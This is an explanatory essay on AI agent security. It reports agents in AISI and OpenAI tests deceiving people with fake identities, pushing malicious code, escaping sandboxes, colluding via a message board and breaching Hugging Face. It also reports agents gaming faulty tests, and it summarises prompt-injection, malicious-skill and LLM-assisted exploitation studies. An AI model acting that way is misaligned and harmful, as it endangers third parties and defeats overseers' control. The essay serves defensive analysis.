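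They chose four agents: OpenClaw itself; IronClaw, a security-focused version; Nanobot, whose core is under 6,000 lines of code; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. They installed each on a virtual machine, mostly with the recommended settings, and restored the machine to a clean state before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded what the agent did, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's replies. In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was someone with permission to message the agent. The other five came from a skill, an add-on that tells an agent how to do a new kind of task. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

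The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of those that applied to each agent.

| Protection under test | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and tools run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing of the host computer | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
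| Limits on outside communication | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs that attackers can't alter | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The worst gap was in separation. None of the four agents kept one tool's output away from the next tool, because everything went into the same text for the model to read. All four also revealed one user's secret to another user who asked for it. This resembles the problem with Hardy's compiler, because an agent that serves two people with one set of rights cannot reliably track whose rights it is using. Permissions were coarse where they existed at all. IronClaw had four, including one for reading files in its workspace. Log entries can name the wrong person, and most of the agents also kept their logs in ordinary files that a malicious skill could overwrite, so a firm might not be able to rely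 on them.

Sandboxing worked much better. It stopped all five attacks on Nanobot's host computer and four of the five on IronClaw's and NemoClaw's. But Nanobot's sandbox runs only on Linux and is off by default, so many of its users won't have this protection.

Pirch and colleagues credit IronClaw's result to its emphasis on security and its smaller set of features. The smaller feature set may matter more, because only seven attacks succeeded against Nanobot too, even though more attacks applied to it than to IronClaw. The researchers also play down the choice of model. They ran the main tests with an open model, Qwen3.5. When they switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks fell only from seven to six on IronClaw, but from 16 to five on OpenClaw. They hadn't adapted their attacks to GPT-5.5, so five is probably too low. Still, a cautious model seems to make a large difference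 to an agent with few other protections.

### An identity for the agent

The most direct way to fix the log is to give the agent its own account. The firm could create an account called "invoice agent", with access to the invoice folder but not the payroll. The log would then record the agent's deletions separately from the clerk's. Zero trust doesn't achieve this by itself, because an agent that uses the clerk's login passes the same checks as the clerk.

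A separate account can still have too many rights, so a second proposal is to make each grant narrow and brief. The agent would receive a token that can read a single mail folder and expires in an hour, instead of one that gives access to the whole mailbox for months. Anyone who stole the token would get little. But it is hard to know in advance what a task needs. If a supplier's invoice refers to a contract, the agent has to stop and ask for access to it. A firm that tires of these interruptions will probably grant broader access.

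The third proposal concerns services outside the firm, which have no reason to recognise an account called "invoice agent". The firm's login system could issue a signed statement that the clerk has authorised this agent to do specific things until a set time. The supplier's website could check the signature, identify both the clerk and the agent, and refuse any request outside those limits. If the agent passed part of the work to a second agent, the statement would need to record that step, and the second agent should get no more rights than the first. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, began work on agent identity in 2025, and NIST did so in 2026.

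Signed delegation would show who authorised an agent and for what, but it can't show that the clerk wanted a particular action. If the signed statement allows payments of up to £500 and a stranger's email persuades the agent to pay £400, the signature is valid and the payment is within the limit. The malicious TanStack packages also had accurate signed records.

These proposals also need the sites that agents use to cooperate. Educated Guesswork, a blog about Internet security, points out that a browser's built-in agent works on sites that have no special support for agents, whether or not the site agrees.

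### Approval prompts

Many agents ask their user before they do anything risky, which restores the human judgement that the permission system assumed. But people who see many prompts stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Pirch and colleagues warn that malicious skills can exploit this fatigue, along with people's tendency to grant a program more access than it needs.

Suppose the clerk's agent asks for approval forty times a day, or 800 times over twenty working days. If one of those prompts is dangerous, the clerk will probably have clicked "Allow" many times with no bad result before it appears, and learned that reading the prompts is a waste of time. The clerk delegated the work to save time, but checking every step properly could take as long as filing the invoices by hand.

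The approval prompt may also be misleading. If the model writes the description of what it is about to do, a stranger's hidden text can influence that description. For example, the user might be asked to approve "Send the summary to the client" when the address belongs to someone else. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should therefore fill in the recipient, the amount and the file names from the command itself.

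Showing fewer approval prompts would help more than rewording them. An agent could read and draft without asking, and ask only before it sends money or data out of the firm or does something irreversible. That works only if the firm has first limited what the agent can reach, because no human checks the actions it takes without asking. A prompt that the clerk approves without reading is arguably worse for the clerk than no prompt, because the log then records the clerk's approval.

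### Amazon v. Perplexity

So far the clerk's permission has been enough, and the problem has been what the agent does with it. In a dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop through a customer's Amazon account, Amazon argues that the customer's permission isn't enough when an agent uses Amazon's website. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* reports that the two companies agreed in November 2024 to pause such shopping, and that Perplexity allowed it again when it released Comet.

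In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, to identify its agents openly and to respect Amazon's decisions about them. In a public statement, Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps, which it said operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and said Comet gave customers a much worse shopping experience. In the letter, Amazon also raised concerns about the security of customers' data, which were reasonable because Brave had shown that a Reddit comment could hijack Comet.

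Perplexity answered that the agent belongs to the user. In a post reprinted in Sneos' *Intelligent reply to Perplexity cofounder blog post* (2025), the company wrote that the assistant visits a site with "your credentials, your permissions, and your rights" and can't do anything the user can't. It said companies have no right to discriminate against people based on which AI they use. Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a rival that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

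Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (*US court blocks Perplexity's AI shopping bot from Amazon*, 2026). She relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against a company that kept using its site after Facebook objected. Just over a week later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

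At the hearing in June, the judges debated what an agent resembles. According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity instead compared Comet to a browser that fills in an address at the checkout. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the court never chose between the two sides' comparisons.

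The appeals court based its decision of 4 August 2026 on how Comet works. The agent takes screenshots of the page on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next. Only the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The law punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that the customer, using the agent as a tool, is the person accessing Amazon, and it cancelled Chesney's order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that the judges feared Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of such browsers into criminals.

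FindLaw (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court on 18 August to reconsider. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

The ruling does not establish that a user's permission generally overrides a site's. The court wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and Ropes & Gray think an agent that contacted Amazon from Perplexity's own servers might be treated differently. The ruling also treats the customer as the one who acts, much as an audit log does, and the court did not have to decide whether the customer meant each click. That is a sensible way to avoid treating shoppers as hackers, but it doesn't help anyone work out what happened when an agent buys the wrong thing.

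Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a contract, an approach that worked for LinkedIn. LinkedIn could not use the same hacking law to stop a company called hiQ from copying public profiles, but it won $500,000 and a permanent ban after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. To enforce its terms against an agent, though, Amazon has to recognise the agent first. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, found no documented way for a website to identify Comet, whose requests appear to come from the user's home. Perplexity wants this, and wrote in its post that an assistant must be "indistinguishable from you". A separate identity would let Amazon tell the agent's orders from the customer's when an order is disputed, but it would also let Amazon block the agent, so Perplexity has a strong reason not to provide one.

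## Staying within the task, and separate workers staying separate

Giving the invoice agent its own account limits what it can reach, but doesn't limit what it will try to do. The firm never had to think about this with ordinary software, because a calendar app that can't reach the mail server just shows an error message. Designers could therefore treat a program's task as a limit on what it would do.

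An agent that meets the same obstacle may look for a way around it that nobody considered. In July 2026, two organisations with long experience of testing AI models found that their agents had gone much further than expected.

### The AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. It uses simulated networks called cyber ranges, where an agent might have to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine exercise that compared a new range with an existing one in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live Internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single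 run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One member of the public was suspicious enough to open the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

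AISI had deliberately allowed Internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, a combination that ordinary customers don't get. No agent broke out of its sandbox. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

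AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Mistaking the maintainer for part of the exercise is a different fault from sending the code while knowing the maintainer was real, though the maintainer would have received the same code either way.

Most of the actions in the ten runs came from one sustained effort by one agent, which left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The incident shows that such behaviour is possible, but because the ten runs are not independent, 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often it happens.

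AISI had allowed Internet access so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The engineers who reused Ariane 4's software made a similar mistake by relying on reasoning that applied to the earlier rocket. AISI now requires its staff to justify Internet access for each evaluation, and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. In July its general security monitoring noticed unusual data leaving a test system about three days after the activity began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

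### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Also in July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their task was ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI's technical report explains that the sandboxes had no direct Internet access, but agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. That service could reach the Internet, and many workloads used the same credential to access it. OpenAI had assumed that a sandbox without Internet access was isolated, that agents would use the package service only to get packages, and that agents in different sandboxes would work separately. All three assumptions failed at the package service. Agents used it to leave messages for each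 other, and because they shared a credential, they could at first do this without exploiting a security flaw. They also found flaws in the service that let them reach the Internet.

There had been warnings for weeks. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the Internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Heavy traffic from the agents then crashed the service on 4 July, and staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. The leaders of that response didn't know how significant the messages were. Staff removed the shared credential and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

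OpenAI seems to have treated these warnings mainly as problems with a service, although they were also evidence of what its agents would do. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

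OpenAI has since measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also found that its auto-review system, in which another model checks risky actions, would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

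These results suggest that a customer's agent is much less likely to behave this way. But OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary in its technical report, and it designed the new test after it knew what had gone wrong. The production instructions also make the behaviour rarer but don't rule it out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is now isolating its sandboxes more strictly and training its models to stop when a task is broken.

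### What insider-risk teams would miss

Insider-risk programmes look for debts, grievances and plans to leave. An agent has none of these, and it has no career to lose. AISI and OpenAI both concluded that the agents were trying to complete their tasks, as a conscientious employee would.

The difficulty of the task was a better warning sign. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to take part. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around an obstacle by unintended means, which probably made them more likely to try it again. A firm deciding which agents to watch could start with those that have been stuck for a long time.

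Comparing an agent with its peers may not reveal misbehaviour. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's chief scientist, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* adds that about 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began took part, and that 95% of the participants ran the same internal model. Software that looks for accounts behaving unlike their peers could easily have missed this, because most of the peers were attacking too. An agent's past behaviour is also a less reliable guide to what it will do once its developer replaces the model.

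Unusual network or account activity is still a useful signal, and it eventually exposed both incidents. Monitors can also read the reasoning that a model writes as it works, which employers can't do with human workers. OpenAI says its current monitoring of this reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight.

### Separation of duties

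Separation of duties is a common safeguard for actions too risky to leave to one person. At the accounting firm, the clerk enters a payment and the manager approves it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same principle for computer systems in 1975, comparing it to a lock that needs two keys.

The protection depends on the two people making different mistakes. Suppose the clerk and the manager each miss one false invoice in twenty. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only one false invoice in 400. If they always miss the same ones, the manager's approval adds nothing and one in twenty still gets through. Human colleagues are never fully independent, since they may be friends or both be tired at the end of the month. But they have different memories and experience, and each takes a personal risk by covering for the other.

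Engineers made the same assumption about software that had to be very reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it, that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

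The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. To find out how often two or more should fail on the same test by chance, Knight and Leveson started with each program's own failure rate, p₁, p₂ and so on. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given test is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If P₁ is the chance that exactly one program fails, the expected number of joint failures in a million tests is 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁). The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives this as 127. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

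About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. Programs from one university shared failures with programs from the other, so having a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

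Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs and that it did not mean N-version programming never works. Some supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misrepresenting it.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, wrote 69 programs from the 1986 specification, and 48 passed the first 200 tests. A million further tests produced 429 joint failures, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The Shape of Code found that the programs in each language had almost the same number of joint failures, between 424 and 426, so using different languages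 did little to prevent shared mistakes. Many of the shared faults came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the others averaged more than 400 failures each. In those groups, using three programs instead of one achieved very little, presumably because at least two of the three had the same fault. A company that builds only one group can't be sure in advance which kind it has.

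### Models that make the same mistakes

The same problem arises when a firm uses one model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, pairs agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

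These figures show that models' errors are far from independent. But random choice is a low baseline, because good multiple-choice questions include tempting wrong answers, and people might also agree more often than chance. Kim and colleagues didn't test people on the same questions, so the figures can't show that two models are less independent than two clerks.

Buying the second model from a different company seems to help only slightly. After controlling for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first set of questions and 7 on the second, where the comparison also controlled for shared architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared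 more errors. The models in the study are now old, but this pattern gives little reason to expect better ones to err more independently.

For the accounting firm, a second agent with its own account is therefore not necessarily an independent second party. If the invoice agent and the approving agent run the same model and read the same invoice, a false bank account number or a stranger's hidden instruction may fool both. The log would still show two principals and two approvals. It would be safer for the approver to work from different information, such as the bank details the firm already has for the supplier. Ordinary software can compare the account number on file with the one on the invoice, without relying on a model's judgment.

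### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also lose their independence after they start work, by seeing what other agents have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study this. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

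Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this.

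Vaid also tested a reviewer that ran the same model as the workers. It let through only one of 172 cheats. But the cheats still went into the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw one went on to cheat. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

Warnings worked best before the system accepted a cheat. When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was recorded as accepted. Adding a line that an audit had overturned the acceptance also helped, though less, reducing copying from 96% to 68%. An approver who approves one invoice without a purchase order may therefore do more damage among agents than among clerks, if every agent can read the decision and take it as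 permission.

Starting fresh was more effective. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The notes have to be clean, though. AISI's later agents picked up an earlier agent's accounts along with its instructions.

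The experiments have limits. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. About four-fifths of the agents ran one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so it would be rash to conclude that one company's agents don't copy cheats. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

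In the Hugging Face incident, one agent influenced another in a similar way outside a designed experiment. The first agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no right to approve the action. Separation of duties among agents therefore needs software that checks who is approving, because an agent may accept approval from anyone.

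Some agents on the message board refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others. But the attack could continue as long as some agents were willing, so refusals had much less effect than under separation of duties, where one refusal is enough to stop a payment.

### When a model reviews its own code

Software teams commonly require a second developer to review each change. As models write more of the code, teams may be tempted to give the review to another copy of the same model, which is cheap and always available. Vaid's reviewer shows that this can work well when the problem is a broken rule and the evidence is in the code.

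A shared misunderstanding is harder to catch. If the model misread the specification when it wrote the code, a second copy may misread it the same way and approve the result. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models to grade other models' answers. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also marked down correct answers it would have got wrong.

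The firm could keep the same-model review for broken rules and check the code's meaning another way. For an invoicing program, someone who knows the client's business could work out the correct totals for a few awkward invoices without looking at the code, then check that the program gives the same totals. The agent that writes the code shouldn't see those tests beforehand. Vaid likewise recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Tests can still miss faults, since all the faulty programs in the 1986 experiment had passed 200 of them.

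The investigators of the Hugging Face incident faced the same difficulty. They had too many messages and transcripts to read themselves, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to look for patterns. About 5% of the agents that joined the attack ran the same model, and the investigators listed their reliance on it among the report's limitations.

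## Defences that relied on attackers' time being scarce

The agents described so far worked for the accounting firm or for a laboratory testing them. Attackers can use agents too, which reduces the time they must spend on attacks that need patience. The firm assumed that nobody has weeks to spend comparing every contract with every invoice. To send the firm a believable false invoice, a thief has to learn who its suppliers are, what they usually charge and how they write, and a thief with the skill to do that can usually find a richer victim.

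### Why most people are never attacked

Most people reuse passwords and put off updates, yet come to no harm in a given year. This is hard to explain if, as people in security often say, a system is only as strong as its weakest link. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, argues that most people escape harm because an attacker who wants money has to make a profit on average, counting failed attempts. Knowing a dog's name might open the occasional bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

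In its simplest form, an attack pays only if

p × V > c,

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is what the attacker gains from a success, and c is the cost of trying one target. Florêncio and Herley's full version adds up the gains over users who differ, and reduces them by the chance that a bank stops the fraud.

This protects careless people when most other people are careful. The attacker usually can't tell who used their dog's name as a password without trying it, so the failed attempts on everyone else reduce the attacker's profit.

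Herley developed the argument in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. Some attacks, such as mass phishing, take little more work for a million targets than for a thousand. Most kinds of attack need some work on each target, which limits how many people they can reach. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that an attacker who has to work on each target needs victims who are visibly much more valuable than average. There are also too few criminals to work on every user individually. Even if two million people attacked two billion Internet users, each attacker would have a thousand users to deal with.

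Herley called cost "the principal brake on attacker effort", and wrote that if attacks cost nothing, people could not safely neglect any defence. He thought the cost would never reach zero, and that still holds, but an attack becomes profitable well before that point.

The argument applies only to strangers who want money. A spy or a vengeful former employee may attack at a loss, although even a spy agency has a limited number of skilled staff.

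### An invented example

Suppose a thief sends a carefully researched email to each of 10,000 small firms, and one email in five works and brings in $50. The average gain is $10 per email. If a person has to do the research and each email costs $40, the attack costs $400,000 and brings in $100,000. If an agent can do the same work for $1 per email, the attack costs $10,000 and makes a profit of $90,000, even though the firms' defences haven't changed.

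When it costs $40 to write to each firm, the firms are safe partly because the thief doesn't know which of them will fall for the email. A thief who knew could write only to those 2,000 firms, spend $80,000 and make a profit of $20,000. Herley worked out how well a thief must be able to tell good targets from the rest when good ones are rare. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the thief needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the thief must find signs that are about 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest. An agent that reads thousands of company websites might make this sorting cheaper too.

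Some defences, such as reversing stolen transfers, don't depend on the thief's time. If banks reversed 95% of these transfers, the average gain would fall to 50 cents, and even an attempt that cost $1 would lose money. Herley thought turning access into money was much harder than it looked. Thieves who stole bank passwords needed people to pass the money on, and could use each person only once or twice before the banks began to cancel transfers.

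### What rested on slow attackers

Patching schedules are the clearest example. Many organisations install updates once a month, although a published fix can help attackers find the flaw it repairs. The delay was less risky than it might seem because turning a flaw into a working attack took skilled labour. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams argued that the large amount of initial work makes attackers delay. They predicted that mass attackers would usually exploit only one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Records of attacks, drawn from two million attack signatures, supported all three predictions.

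Disclosure periods also assume that attackers' time is scarce. A researcher who finds a flaw often gives the software's maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. This works if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, or if the few who do keep quiet and use it sparingly. Maintainers make a similar assumption when they postpone fixing a bug because an attack looks too difficult to build.

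Obscurity protected software because looking for flaws in a little-used program was a poor use of an attacker's time. Anyone looking for flaws has to understand the program first, and that can take as long for a program with a thousand users as for one with a million. Honest researchers also had little reason to look, since small projects rarely pay rewards. Simple flaws could therefore remain in obscure programs for years.

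Small organisations benefited in the same way. An accounting firm could sensibly rely on passwords and a firewall, without security staff, as long as capable attackers were busy elsewhere. Its security depended on what skilled attackers' labour cost, even if nobody at the firm knew this.

### Cheaper searches and cheaper blackmail

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that language models would change this calculation. Before these models, an attacker could put a lot of work into one valuable target or run a generic attack on millions, but almost never both. Ransomware, for example, encrypts every victim's files because most people want their files back. A particular victim might pay more to keep a secret, but finding that secret used to require a person to read the victim's email.

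To test the idea on obscure software, the researchers chose 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for flaws. The model reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them highly severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 for each highly severe flaw, not counting the researchers' time. They thought the attack was still too expensive to be worthwhile. When they reported the flaws, only one developer replied and fixed the extension.

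They also searched about half a million emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and found just over 300 passwords, but nearly a third of its results were wrong. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% of its results correct, and cost roughly $60 to $100. A stronger model, given one employee's emails together, worked out that he was having an affair with a colleague. Running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

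A criminal can tolerate an unreliable model. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that if one attack in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that didn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. Their statements about models' limits are out of date. They wrote that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, but by the following year models were helping to find new flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites.

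In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The attackers still had to check the agent's results, because it exaggerated them and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. The case shows that a small staff can attack many organisations with much less of its own labour, though not that such a campaign would make money, since the attackers were spies rather than thieves.

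In its August 2026 technical report on its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI told organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or is limited by how much people can attend to and coordinate. It also warned that agents can combine weaknesses that look minor when assessed one at a time, which is how many companies decide what to fix first. OpenAI has strong evidence that agents can do this, because its own agents did it, but its claim that criminals will soon use groups of agents in the same way is a forecast.

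### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Flaws found in PHP tested how much time defenders have left. In May 2026, Calif, a security company that pairs its researchers with AI models, published *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP*. A more serious pair of flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, followed. They could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, which stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. A small team of maintainers had known of the problem for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). Leaving such a bug unfixed is reasonable only if the attack will remain too hard to build. In early August 2026, Calif's researchers built it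 with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

They reported the flaws privately to the PHP Foundation. The repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). The flaws stayed secret for about ten weeks. On 20 October, their catalogue numbers began to appear on forums with an exaggerated severity score, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. PHP released the fix the next day.

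Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attempt also came before the leaks on the forums, so somebody may have found the flaws independently or heard about them early. CrowdSec, which sells protection for websites, reports in *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) that it had blocked 17 Internet addresses before the flaws' public records appeared.

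On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the attempts had since grown into the millions, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. By 26 October, CrowdSec had seen 1,187 IP addresses try to exploit the flaws, with no sign of mass exploitation. By late October, researchers had confirmed some successful attacks but no mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

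The emergency response probably helped. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the fix (Dowling, 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*). But the response can't be the whole explanation, because many servers were running outdated versions of PHP (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), and InfoQ describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they used PHP at all.

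A better explanation is that the attack needed work on each target. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026), experts said that most of the published attack programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Attackers had to adapt them to each system. Many unpatched servers therefore seem to have survived October for the reason Herley gave: nobody had done the work of attacking them individually.

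At least one group apparently did that work. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign found by the security company Dream, which attributed it to a Chinese group. The attackers tailored the PHP attack to one make of firewall and combined it with a second flaw. They started with about 19,000 of these firewalls, narrowed the list to 240 and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. They only left themselves a way back into 22 of them, and then concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation linked to the US government.

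This is close to the mixture of breadth and depth Carlini and colleagues had predicted. Dream found that the attackers had installed Claude Code and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but did not establish how much of the work the models did. The US cybersecurity agency declined to comment on Dream's report. Another company, GreyNoise, had counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October.

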